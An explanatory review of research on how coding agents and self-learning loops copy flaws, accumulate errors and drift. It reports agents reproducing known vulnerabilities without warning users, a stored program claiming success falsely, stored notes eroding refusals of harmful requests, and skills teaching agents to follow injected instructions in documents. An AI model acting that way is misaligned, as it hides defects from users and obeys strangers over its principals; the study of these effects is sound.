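The best evidence on current agents comes from *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. The researchers took 20 places in five open-source projects where a programmer had once made a memory-safety mistake, such as writing data without checking that it fits. They removed the code there and asked an agent to rewrite it from a short description. Each task had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project had the necessary check and one where it didn't. The researchers ran the finished program on an input known to crash it if the vulnerability was present.

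All five agents wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure. The difference ranged from 25.0 to 49.0 percentage points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91.0 per cent of attempts secure to 42.0 per cent when the similar code was insecure. The remaining 58 per cent include any attempts that failed to build, so its copy rate was at most 58 per cent.

In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to write part of OpenSC, a program for working with smart cards. In both versions of the task, it found nearly identical code for another brand of card and copied it. The existing code checked the length of a file path only in the secure version, and so did the agent's code. Without the check, the program crashed. In the secure version, the agent said it was copying the block verbatim, so it may have included the check more because of the example than out of caution.

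The agents' memory of these public projects can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both versions. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the original source code in half of its runs, but the researchers had switched off network access.

The 35.4 points are the difference between showing a good example and showing a bad one, so they overstate the harm done by the bad one alone. In a second experiment, three agents built 96 small web applications, either alone, as a baseline, or next to finished applications that the new one didn't need. Insecure finished applications lowered the share of correct and secure new ones by an average of 3.4 points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

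These effects are much smaller, probably because the agents could do the job without reading the neighbouring code. In the first experiment, the agents had to study the surrounding code, and the researchers had chosen tasks with something similar to copy. A learning loop resembles the first experiment in supplying similar code to copy, because it retrieves the closest match, but it can resemble the second when that match isn't very close.

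In the web experiment, neighbours with flaws that couldn't occur in the new application had small and inconsistent effects. The agents mainly repeated mistakes that fitted the task, whereas Codex had written worse code after being shown unrelated bugs. The experiments differ too much to prove that models have changed, but the newer result suggests that a corpus full of database mistakes wouldn't make a file-download function much worse.

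Agents were less selective about what they took from a relevant example. When the prompt told them to follow the existing style, they gained more from secure neighbours and lost more from insecure ones. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code weakened both effects compared with that instruction. Agents given the warning seem to have relied less on the neighbours altogether, without separating the useful parts from the faulty ones.

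### Whether stronger models repair what they see

Current models can often find vulnerabilities, so one might reasonably expect them to notice a flawed example and fix it. The researchers took vulnerable code that three agents had written in the memory-safety tasks and asked the agents, in separate conversations, whether it contained bugs and why they had written it that way. They also checked whether the agents had warned the user when they finished the task.

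| Agent | Found the bug when asked to review | Said it had followed similar flawed code | Warned the user unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra was the best of the three at finding its own bugs, but it never mentioned one unless asked. The reviews probably overstate the agents' ability to find bugs slightly, because the researchers requested them only for vulnerable code and didn't measure how often the agents would report bugs in good code. An agent's explanation of its own reasons may also be unreliable, although here it is consistent with the effect of changing the surrounding code.

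Even the newest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote less secure code when the similar code they were shown was insecure. A general reminder to follow good security practice raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure code to 100 per cent with secure examples, but only to 68.0 per cent with insecure ones. Five models are too few to show whether the effect grows or shrinks as models improve, but the results do show that a model can copy a flaw it has the knowledge to avoid.

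A model can do worse with wrong code than without it, even when it is told the code is wrong. Stoica and Rebedea (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, compared fixing a wrong solution with writing a new one, using about 3,000 submissions to the programming-contest site Codeforces. Three models from the GPT-5 family solved more problems from scratch, even when the wrong solution needed only a small repair. Contest problems are short and self-contained, though, and starting again is much harder in a large project.

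Models can also reproduce bugs when they adapt old code to a new setting. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) studies code that causes a bug when it is moved to a different context, like the download function that was safe behind a fixed menu. In nearly 60 per cent of 1,250 failed attempts to adapt such code, the models overlooked the bug and reproduced it. This figure covers only failed attempts, so it isn't an overall copy rate, but it suggests that when models fail, they more often miss the problem than see it and choose the wrong repair.

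### Back to the download function

The invoice request has most of the features that encourage copying. The stored function does nearly the same job, its flaw applies directly to the new task, and the developer probably wants the two functions to look alike. Path traversal was also among the three types of flaw that increased most when agents had instructions to follow the existing style and the neighbouring web applications contained those flaws.

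If the stored function had included the path check, the generator would probably have copied that too. The check is missing, and a second developer who asks for something "like our existing download code" makes the generator more likely to omit it again. The agent would have a fair chance of finding the omission if asked to review the result.

The number of examples also matters, and each stored copy adds another. Given the same instruction to follow the existing style, all three agents scored lower with five insecure neighbours than with one.

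## How a stored error spreads through later outputs

The invented company's corpus now has two download functions without a path check, and the next request for a download page could add a third. How many more flaws the corpus gains depends on how often the generator copies existing flaws, how often it introduces new ones, and which of these the acceptance check catches.

### A simple model

A short calculation with invented values shows how these rates interact. Its results are not estimates for any real corpus.

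Let $d$ be the share of corpus entries that are defective. For each task, the system retrieves one entry, which is defective with probability $d$. If it is, the generator copies the defect with probability $c$, the copy rate. Whenever the generator doesn't copy a defect, it makes a fresh one, of any kind, with probability $b$. The check misses a share $m$ of the fresh defects. It accepts all sound code. It also accepts every copied defect, because the same kind of check has already passed the original.

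Without a check, $m=1$ and everything the generator writes goes into the corpus. The chance that a new entry is defective is then

$$dc+(1-dc)\,b$$

Generated entries gradually outnumber the ones the corpus started with, and the defective share settles at the point where new entries are exactly as likely to be defective as existing ones. Setting the expression equal to $d$ and solving gives

$$d^*=\frac{b}{b+(1-b)(1-c)}$$

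If $b=0.10$ and the generator never copies defects, 10 per cent of the corpus ends up defective. With a copy rate of 0.5 the share settles at 18 per cent, and with a copy rate of 0.9 it settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10), or 53 per cent. The generator makes fresh mistakes at the same rate in all three cases, and the additional defects are copies of earlier defects, some of which were themselves copies.

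Getting there takes a long time. If the corpus starts with $n_0$ sound entries and has grown to $n$, the expected share is roughly

$$d(n)\approx d^*\left[1-\left(\frac{n_0}{n}\right)^{1-c+bc}\right]$$

At a copy rate of 0.9, a corpus that started with 100 sound entries would be about 19 per cent defective at 1,000 entries and 31 per cent at 10,000, and the defective share would still be rising.

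Now suppose a check catches 70 per cent of fresh defects, so $m=0.3$. The system discards rejected code, so the long-run share depends only on what gets in:

$$d=\frac{dc+(1-dc)\,mb}{dc+(1-dc)\,mb+(1-dc)(1-b)}$$

The top line is the defective code that the check accepts, and the bottom line adds the sound code. If the check also caught 70 per cent of copied defects, $0.3\,dc$ would replace the first $dc$ in both lines. Solving for $d$ gives these long-run shares:

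| Check | Copy rate 0.5 | Copy rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 53% |
| Catches 70% of fresh defects but no copies | 7% | 37% |
| Catches 70% of fresh defects and of copies | 4% | 5% |

At the higher copy rate, a check that stops 70 per cent of fresh defects but no copies lowers the long-run share by only about 30 per cent. Such a check loses much of its value because each defect it misses can keep producing copies that it also misses. The assumption that every copy passes is extreme, but it fits the download functions, which all face similar tests.

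Some systems overwrite an old entry with the new version instead of keeping both. Each time the generator rewrites a sound entry, the entry becomes defective with probability $mb$. A defective one becomes sound with probability $(1-b)(1-c)$. The share settles where the two flows balance:

$$d^*=\frac{mb}{mb+(1-b)(1-c)}$$

With $m=0.3$, this gives 6 per cent at a copy rate of 0.5 and 25 per cent at 0.9. The 25 per cent figure is well below 37 per cent because a successful rewrite removes the bad entry, while a growing corpus keeps it alongside the good one. *RoMeRL* (2026), a study of agent memory, uses the same kind of two-way model and shows that an error's average lifetime is at most one divided by the chance of repair. At a copy rate of 0.9 the chance of repair is 0.09, so a defect would survive about 11 rewrites on average.

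### When several examples agree

The model retrieves one entry at a time, but Voyager retrieves five and EHRAgent four. Several examples with the same flaw may be more persuasive than one. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a loop that stores facts instead of code. A language model answered a question about an invented company after reading eight records, and its answer went into the store as a new record. The store started with ten records, nine of which gave the same wrong figure, and the loop ran for 150 steps without deleting anything.

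Nearly every run ended with a store that was either mostly right or almost entirely wrong. Only 3.6 per cent of 220 runs finished in the gap between the two groups, compared with the 20.6 per cent expected from an even spread. The runs diverged early. In each of two runs of the model Gemma 3 27B, for example, seven of the first eight retrieved records were false. The model gave the right figure anyway in one run, and the store finished 6.9 per cent false, but in the other it repeated the wrong figure, and the store finished 99.4 per cent false.

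The runs split because the model was more likely to repeat the falsehood when more of the retrieved records contained it, so each false answer made another more likely. When Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a biased coin that ignored the records, up to 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle. An average such as the 53 per cent above could therefore describe any single corpus poorly. Two companies with the same generator and check might end up with very different collections, depending on the first few entries they accepted.

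The outcome also depends on how the system chooses records. The eight records came from a random draw, and choosing them by embedding similarity instead changed the share of runs that ended on the false side by 50 percentage points in one setting and by about 7 in another. The simple model also assumes a random draw, which most real retrieval doesn't use.

One of the checks tested made things worse. It admitted only answers that agreed with most of the existing records, so in a store that was already mostly false, it accepted the falsehood and rejected corrections. With every model, the store ended 99.3 per cent false. A reviewer who approves code because it matches the company's existing functions could have a similar effect.

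A generator should be somewhat less likely to copy an error in code than the invented figure, because it already knows a good deal about programming and could not have known the figure. Knowledge helped with real facts, but the copy rate stayed high. When all the records shared a falsehood, models repeated it 71 per cent of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41 per cent of the time for those they knew best.

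### Three agents and four storage policies

Xiong and colleagues tested the loop with three agents on actual tasks. EHRAgent, the medical-records agent, answered 2,392 questions. AgentDriver, which plans a car's path over the next few seconds, handled 2,000 traffic situations and retrieved one earlier case for each. CIC-IoT Agent, which uses network traffic data to identify the type of attack, if any, classified 1,200 samples with three earlier cases in each prompt.

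The researchers tested each agent under four policies, starting with the same small memory each time. The first policy kept that memory fixed, the second stored every result, and the third stored only results that a language model approved. The fourth simulated careful human review by comparing each result with the known correct answer.

| Policy | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
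| Fixed memory | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Store everything | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Store what a model approves | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Store what matches the known answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

The figures are the share of tasks each agent got right. Storing everything was the worst policy for all three, and strict selection was the best. AgentDriver did worse with a model as judge than with no loop at all, so the new entries that this weak check let through did more harm than good. CIC-IoT Agent's score changed little under any policy, which suggests that its task depended less on examples.

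For EHRAgent, the "model judge" only checked whether the agent had signalled that it had finished the task, and the system stored the result if it had. Even this check more than doubled accuracy compared with storing everything, perhaps because it kept out runs in which the agent had got stuck.

The accuracy figures also allow a rough estimate of how many stored records were wrong. When EHRAgent stored everything, it answered about 312 questions correctly. Adding the 100 starting records gives at most 412 good records out of 2,411, so more than four-fifths of the final memory held wrong answers. With the "finished" signal, the same calculation puts the wrong share at 55 per cent or more. An agent whose memory was mostly wrong by the end still scored nearly twice as well as one with a fixed set of 100 good records. A defective entry evidently doesn't ruin every task that retrieves it, and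 code that produces a wrong answer can be mostly right and still useful as an example.

### Following an example or sharing its answer

Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles the task in a retrieved record, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the recorded output. For EHRAgent, they measured the similarity of questions with embeddings and of programs with a code plagiarism detector. As the memory grew, the system found closer matches for each question, and the new programs became more like the recorded ones.

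This correlation could arise without copying, because two nearly identical questions usually have nearly identical correct answers. Another experiment, on AgentDriver, comes closer to isolating the effect of stored errors. The researchers retrieved the same records for each situation but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The agent immediately did better with the corrected records. When it stored everything, or whatever the model judge approved, the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions widened as the run went on.

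The gap widened with use, as expected if errors were building on earlier errors. Better matches could also explain part of the widening, since an agent that finds a more similar record may follow it more closely, mistakes included. Under strict selection, the agent started behind its error-free counterpart, gradually caught up, and was slightly ahead after about 2,000 tasks. The strict policy still let in some small errors, because it accepted any path within a set distance of the correct one, but these evidently did not accumulate into large ones, at least over that many tasks.

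Bad examples also did harm when nothing new was stored. After the researchers added random errors to AgentDriver's starting records and kept the memory fixed, its performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks.

Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. AgentDriver showed the same general trends with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but those models are old now too. The accuracy figures would be different with current models. AgentDriver also outputs a path rather than a program, so the clearest evidence that errors accumulate doesn't come from code.

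### Newer agents

*PreAct* (Li, 2026) provides evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. PreAct is an agent that operates ordinary apps by reading the screen, tapping and typing. After it completes a task, a model turns the record of its actions into a small program. When the same kind of task comes up again, the system runs that program directly, which is up to 13 times faster on some web tasks. Because the system calls the stored program rather than copying from it, any mistake in the program recurs every time it runs.

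In the experiment, one agent stored every program, while another checked each program by rerunning it from a clean start and stored only those that completed the task. Each agent then did the same tasks a second time. On 15 phone tasks, the agent that stored everything solved 1.4 fewer on average than it had the first time, while the agent with the check solved 1.2 more. On six desktop tasks, the agent that stored everything solved 2.4 fewer and the one with the check solved 0.2 more. On 12 web tasks, both did worse, with the agent that stored everything solving 5.75 fewer and the one with the check solving 4.0 fewer. Most of the stored programs no longer worked on the live pages, and the check had left the second agent with almost nothing to reuse.

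The agents had completed these tasks the first time, so the errors came from turning a successful run into a program. One program for adding a contact filled in the form, pressed Save and reported success, but no contact appeared. A system that stores code whenever the original run succeeded would have stored this program. In the test, stored errors recurred when the code was reused, but it covered only one round of reuse on a few dozen tasks, so it doesn't show whether errors would multiply over many rounds.

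An error can also return after the system has stopped using the entry that caused it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. An agent may follow a faulty rule from its memory, and the record of what it did goes into the memory too. If the agent later derives a new rule from that record, the new rule can have the same fault. The invoice function is similar because it carries the flaw under a new name and would keep it even if somebody deleted the original.

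They break the chance of this happening into three factors:

$$P(\text{reproduced and stored})=P(\text{exposed})\times P(\text{faulty}\mid\text{exposed})\times P(\text{stored}\mid\text{faulty, exposed})$$

*Exposed* means that at least one record the agent draws on came from a run whose prompt contained a faulty rule. The factors correspond roughly to $d$, $c$ and the acceptance of copied defects in the simple model. If any factor is zero, the error stops spreading.

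In their experiments, agents wrote guidance for themselves from records of earlier tasks, then either stored it or discarded it after use. Discarding worked better in all four comparisons. On a set of household tasks in a text-based game, Llama 4 Scout succeeded 54.7 per cent of the time when it discarded its guidance and 26.7 per cent when it kept it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model, the figures were 96.0 and 92.7 per cent. Some of the stored rules may have been faulty, but a rule that is right for one task can also mislead an agent on the next.

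Wang, Panaganti and Zhou also looked for inheritance directly. They flagged a stored rule if agents did noticeably worse on the tasks where they retrieved it, then compared rules that had flagged ancestors with rules that had none. In most of the six settings, rules with flagged ancestors were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. This is consistent with error reproduction but doesn't prove it, because the comparison doesn't account for the possibility that related rules came up on harder tasks.

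A smaller test from the same work suggests that bad entries do some harm themselves, but that much of the damage comes from taking up space in the prompt that good examples could have filled. Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks that involved writing code to operate everyday apps. It completed 23 per cent with no skills, 40 per cent with correct skills and 20 per cent with deliberately wrong ones. With wrong skills, it completed only about one task fewer than with none, but about six fewer than with correct ones. EHRAgent's results follow the same pattern, with 13 per cent when it stored everything, 17 per cent with the fixed memory and 39 per cent with strict selection.

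### A package that didn't exist

Errors in AI-written skills have also spread in public. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, written by Eriksen for the security company Aikido, describes one such error. The skills told coding agents to download and run react-codeshift, a nonexistent tool for updating websites built with the React library. A language model had apparently blended the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In January 2026, Eriksen registered the name on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, before an attacker could.

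By then, 237 repositories on GitHub contained the invented name. Eriksen traced them all to a single update from October 2025 that added 47 AI-written skills to a public collection, apparently without human review. At least two of the skills mentioned the package. About 100 of the repositories were direct forks, which are copies of a whole repository. One user had put the skill into more than 30 repositories. There was also a Japanese translation, and one repository had switched to a different download command but kept the invented name.

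Nobody in this chain seems to have run the instruction and looked at the result. Even a crude acceptance check would have caught the mistake, because there was nothing to download. But many owners of the 237 repositories may never have opened this skill, since forking a repository copies everything in it, and Eriksen found no major projects among them. Forking also copies an error exactly, without involving a generator. The case is good evidence that unchecked skills spread, but it doesn't show a model reading the faulty skill and writing a new one with the same fault. Eriksen doesn't establish who or what made the translation.

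Downloads of the new package suggest that somebody was using the skills. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because automated scanners fetch new packages. Downloads of an unused package then usually fall to zero, but this one was downloaded between one and four times a day for the next five days. Eriksen concludes that agents were following the instruction, which is plausible, although a download count doesn't identify who requested the file. The package was an empty placeholder, so it did no harm, but an attacker who had registered the name first could have run code on the machines that downloaded it.

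The collection's maintainers may have since corrected the mistake. Snyk's March audit, *react-modernization* (2026), describes one of the two skills as calling jscodeshift and another existing tool. But a correction in the original doesn't reach a fork until the fork's owner merges it.

The file-serving snippet from 2010 had the same problem on a larger scale. Its original page on GitHub had 204 forks. A community guide for Mozilla developers included the snippet in 2015 and fixed the vulnerability in 2022. But Akhoundali and colleagues found the vulnerable version still on a Stack Overflow page with more than 758,000 views.

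## How a corpus changes as generated entries accumulate

A corpus can get worse even when no single error spreads through it. Stored code goes out of date, near-copies pile up, and an entry that was good enough for one task takes up space in the prompt for another. This gradual change in usefulness or security, with no attacker involved, is called drift. It is harder to study than a copied flaw because researchers can't trace it to a particular entry. Instead, they compare an agent that has the stored material with one that doesn't, or follow the same code through many rounds of changes.

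### Skills written before the task

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help agents on 87 tasks, such as estimating flood risk from river data or building a spreadsheet. Agents attempted every task without skills and again with curated skills, which people had written and checked. Three of the agents also attempted the tasks with skills they had written themselves.

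| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Curated skills raised agents' scores by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, while self-written skills left them 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. This is weaker evidence against letting agents build their own libraries than it looks, because the agents wrote these skills before doing the task. In one session, an agent read the task and wrote skills that might help, but was told not to solve it. In a fresh session, an agent then attempted the task with those skills. A learning loop works in the opposite order, storing code after it has passed a check.

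Li and colleagues also read a small sample of runs, chosen because results with and without the skills differed so widely. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs, the agent never opened or mentioned its skills. In the Claude Code runs, both sessions shared a single trial, and writing the skill could use up the effort meant for the task. One agent produced a correct 3D model while preparing its skill, saved it in a temporary folder because it wasn't supposed to solve the task yet, and never submitted an answer.

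Some skills were wrong. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, an agent wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. Both later attempts ran the script without questioning it and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The curated skill had warned against this conversion. Ten days later, however, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, which makes it less clear that the agent's skill was wrong.

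These causes don't fully explain the results. A skill that is never opened should not change the score, so unopened skills can't explain why Codex scored 11.3 points lower than it did with no skills. A few runs were missing, but they could explain only about one point of the gap for Codex and three for Gemini.

The benefit of the curated skills is probably overstated as well. Li and colleagues chose them from the best quarter of available skills, and reviewers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Curated skills added an average of 16.6 points across all 18 combinations of model and agent software in the main experiment, but only 11.6 on the software engineering tasks.

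### Skills written after a success

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE-Autoskill*, tested an agent that writes skills after attempting tasks, as in a learning loop. The agent first attempted 75 tasks from the same benchmark without skills. If it had a successful run of a task, it turned the record of that run into a skill and attempted the task five more times with the skill available. It produced usable skills for 47 tasks. On those tasks it scored 85.24 per cent with its own skills, 81.17 per cent with human-written ones and 74.92 per cent with none.

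These skills describe something that worked, which is the most obvious difference from the previous experiment. The agent's software also lists the available skills in the prompt at the start of every task, so the agent is less likely to overlook them. The skills also helped a different agent, Hermes, which ran on the same GPT-5.5 model. It scored 59.0 per cent on the 47 tasks without skills and 82.8 per cent with them.

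However, the agent reused each skill on the task it came from, which is much easier than reusing it on a new one. Some skills contained file names, folders or number ranges from the original run. One skill for controlling a heating system included a calibration procedure that had worked once but was unreliable when the sensor noise changed. The success rate on that task fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retesting on the same task may overstate the benefit.

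The 47 tasks also suited the agent. Over all 75, it scored 59.67 per cent with human-written skills but 53.42 per cent with its own, because tasks for which it had no skill of its own counted as zero. The published averages imply that the agent scored almost nothing on the other 28 tasks without help, and about 24 per cent with human-written skills. Storing its successes made the agent more reliable at work it could already do, while human-written skills also helped with some work it couldn't do alone.

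A second benchmark, with 100 versions of 20 tasks, gave a less favourable result. The agent completed 43 per cent with no skills, 48 per cent with skills it wrote itself and 72 per cent with human-written ones. Its own skills provided only about a sixth of the benefit of the human-written ones.

The two studies are compatible, because skills based on a successful run can help while skills written in advance can waste effort or mislead. But both studies test skills soon after an agent has written them, so neither measures drift, which is how a collection changes as it grows and ages.

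### More entries in the same space

Li and colleagues counted about 37,000 public skills in January 2026 and just over 2 million in a later snapshot. They removed duplicates from the later count only within each source, so it may include the same skill more than once. They scored skills for completeness, clarity, detail and examples, and the average was 6.2 out of 12. People and models both write these files, so the average doesn't measure AI-written skills alone.

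EHRAgent, the medical-records agent, did best with a memory that grew under strict selection, so size is not harmful in itself. Its largest memory gave the worst results, but it also contained many wrong answers. None of the experiments described so far tests size separately, which would mean keeping the useful entries fixed and adding correct but unneeded ones.

The closest evidence in SkillsBench compares tasks by the number of skills supplied with them. Curated skills added 18.0 points on tasks with one skill, 19.0 on those with two or three, and 10.1 on those with four or more. The smaller gain in the last group could mean that extra skills hinder the agent, or the tasks in that group may be harder for other reasons. These results also don't show how many entries a library can hold before the agent has trouble choosing between them.

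A large library can cause problems simply because it doesn't all fit in the prompt. MetaClaw, a system that writes new skills after an agent's conversations with its user, puts at most 21 skills into a prompt: six general ones, ten for the type of task and five about common mistakes. It fills each group in the order in which the library stores them. If the system adds new skills at the end, a better new skill might never reach the agent because older ones fill its group first. In one library of 28 skills, 17 reached the prompt.

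Similarity search avoids this problem but can fill its results with near-duplicates. Suppose the invented company's corpus now holds seven download functions without a path check and one with it, all with similar descriptions. The system retrieves the five closest. If the safe function ranks sixth, the generator receives five versions of the same mistake. Even if all seven were sound, four of the five results would add little new information and might displace a useful function for checking permissions. The generator may also be more likely to follow the examples because they agree, as the models were with invented facts in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

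Merging or removing duplicates would free some of that space. Lin and colleagues' agent can merge overlapping skills and drop ones that keep failing, but the reported tests don't measure the effect of these steps separately.

### Entries that go out of date

Code can become wrong without anyone changing it. For example, the download function might call a storage service through an interface that the provider later replaces. The function was correct when it passed its tests, but the update rule checks each entry only once, so it would not catch the later failure.

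Suppose a company adds the same number of sound entries every month and a share $h$ of the working ones stops working each month. After $T$ months, the share that still works is

$$\frac{1-(1-h)^T}{hT}$$

If 2% of the working entries stopped working each month, a rate invented for illustration, about 80% of the corpus would still work after two years. The other 20% would have passed a genuine check when they were added. The oldest entries would be the most affected, with only around 63% of those from the first month still working.

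A complete break is easier to handle, because new code that copies the old call fails as soon as anyone tests it. The agent may lose time on a bad example, but the acceptance check keeps the failing code out of the corpus. In the PreAct experiment, stored programs for web tasks failed visibly when the live pages no longer matched them.

A deprecated interface is more likely to survive in the corpus if it still works. Tests pass, the generator copies the old call into new entries, and retrieval finds more examples of the old method than of the new one. An entry's date is then a poor guide to the age of the method it uses, so deleting everything written before a certain date would miss recent copies.

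### Fewer ways of doing the same job

Copying can also reduce the variety of solutions in a corpus, even if every solution is correct. A corpus might start with ten entries that do the same job in ten different ways. For each new task, the system picks one entry at random, and the generator writes another in the same way. An approach copied early by chance is then more likely to be picked again. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn.

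At the start, two entries picked at random, with the same entry allowed twice, have a 1 in 10 chance of using the same approach. With $k$ starting approaches, the average chance in the long run is

$$\frac{2}{k+1}$$

For ten approaches, this chance is 2/11, or 18%, the same as with 5.5 equally common approaches. The popular approaches became common because they were copied early, not because they were better. A loop that overwrites old entries loses more variety, because an approach disappears for good when its last entry is overwritten. Without new ideas from the generator, only one approach would eventually remain.

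This picture is simplified, because a capable generator can also come up with methods that aren't in the corpus. But stored guidance can make it less likely to use them. Even the curated skills in SkillsBench lowered the average score on 13 of the 87 tasks. In the runs that Li and colleagues examined, skills sometimes steered agents away from a simpler or better method, or towards software they couldn't debug. The skills gave one correct procedure without explaining when it wasn't worth using. The drops were modest, at most 7.4 points, but agents that wrote new skills from those runs would record the same procedure again.

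A narrow corpus is easier to maintain, and many companies standardise on one way of doing things. But if the standard has a flaw, most of the corpus shares it, and there are few alternatives to compare it with. A new model trained on the corpus can produce code that varies even less.

### Agents extending their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of drift over several rounds. An agent starts with an empty folder and writes a program from a description. It then receives a series of new requirements and must extend its own program to meet each one, with no record of the earlier conversation. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later steps add other programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic corrections. The benchmark has 36 problems with a total of 196 steps.

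Orlanski and colleagues tracked two signs of declining quality. "Verbosity" is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. "Structural erosion" is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they give each function $f$ a mass:

$$\text{mass}(f)=\text{CC}(f)\times\sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with each decision point. SLOC is the number of lines of code. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10. For example, a program might have one 100-line function with a complexity of 20 and four 25-line functions, each with a complexity of 5. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200 and the small ones have 5 × √25 = 25 each, so erosion is 200/300, or 67 per cent.

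That is close to the average of 68 per cent for the 15 agents tested. Erosion increased during 77 per cent of their attempts, and verbosity during 75.5 per cent. The average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, as the agent kept adding nearly identical branches instead of moving the shared code into a helper function.

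Programs grow more complicated as they do more, so Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 34 per cent and verbosity 19 per cent in these projects, compared with 68 and 44 per cent in the agents' code. Erosion had increased in 53 per cent of the human projects. The study reports that agents' code declined several times faster per step. However, a step in the benchmark adds a whole feature, while a saved change in a real project can be a single line.

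Another weakness of the verbosity comparison is that the researchers based some of their patterns on wasteful code they had seen agents write, which made those patterns more likely to match agents' code. But the increase in verbosity over time came almost entirely from duplication, which nearly doubled, while the density of pattern matches hardly changed. An agent that duplicates its own code like this would fill a learning loop's corpus with near-copies.

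Untidy code can still work, and the evidence on correctness is harder to interpret. Every agent failed at least one test on every problem, and the best, using GPT-5.5, passed all tests at 14.8 per cent of steps. The share of steps with the main features working fell from 64.6 per cent at the start of a problem to 35.5 per cent at the end, but later requirements may simply be harder. To isolate the effect of the agent's earlier code, the experiment would need a second group that received a clean program before each step.

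Asking for better code improved its initial quality. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 49 to 21 per cent, but the share of steps at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. Quality still declined from step to step for two of the three models tested with this prompt. It improved over the course of a problem for the third, GPT-5.4, so decline isn't inevitable. Newer, better models are now available and may keep their code tidier.

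This process also differs from retrieval. The agent can see its whole program and rewrite any part of it, while a corpus keeps old entries even if the agent would now write them differently. In both cases, each decision becomes the starting material for the next.

### Reusing tools in riskier places

Security flaws are harder to find in complicated code, but none of the measurements so far included a count of vulnerabilities. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied security directly in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" to mean that an agent changes itself through ordinary use and becomes less safe.

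One of their experiments gave agents two similar tasks in a row. In the first, an agent might write and store a tool that unpacks an archive into a folder. In the second, it had to unpack an archive that might contain a file with a path leading out of that folder. This vulnerability is like the download function's, except that the program writes a file outside the permitted folder instead of reading one. The experiment used 25 such pairs, each covering a different type of vulnerability.

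A model acting as judge rated an average of 65.5 per cent of the second tasks unsafe across the eight models tested as agents, from 56 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 per cent with GPT-4o. In about 35 per cent of all cases, the stored tool was itself vulnerable, which a scan of the tool might catch. In another 31 per cent, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, for instance by leaving out a check between two steps, which a scan of the tool could not catch.

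These rates show that reuse often led to harmful results, but not how much of the harm reuse itself caused. An agent that wrote new code for the second task might have made the same mistake, and the main results don't include that comparison. The cases were also chosen to be risky, and with only 25 of them, each one changes a model's rate by four percentage points. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

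A tool can be adequate for one job and unsafe for another. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that found personal details such as names and phone numbers in customer records. The agent later used it on medical records, where it missed ages and postal codes that could help identify patients. Like the download function behind its fixed menu, the tool was stored without the conditions that had made it acceptable.

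Another experiment did compare an agent's behaviour before and after it accumulated notes. The agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through three rounds of ordinary bug-fixing tasks and wrote down strategies it had learned. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests to write harmful programs before the tasks, and 54.4 per cent with the stored strategies in its prompt. The share of requests for which it produced the harmful program rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Nobody had planted anything in the notes, and the model's weights had not changed. Telling the agent to treat its notes as reference material and make its own decision raised refusals to 66.9 per cent.

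The notes contain strategies rather than code, and refusing a malicious request is a different skill from writing a secure download function. But the result shows that material from harmless work can change how an agent behaves in situations the work never covered.

### Skills that leave out the user's permission

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, found a similar effect in 60 skill libraries and traced it to specific omissions. They studied OpenClaw, a personal agent that reads files and messages and acts on them. Such an agent should ignore instructions that a stranger hides in a document (an attack called indirect prompt injection).

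There was no attacker during the learning phase. A simulated user asked the agent to read something and do the task described in it, such as creating a file, and praised the agent when it finished. After each of twelve conversations, a language model wrote up to three skills based on it. In the test, the user asked the agent only to report on or summarise a new document, but the document contained a similar instruction that the user hadn't approved. The researchers counted how often the agent followed that instruction.

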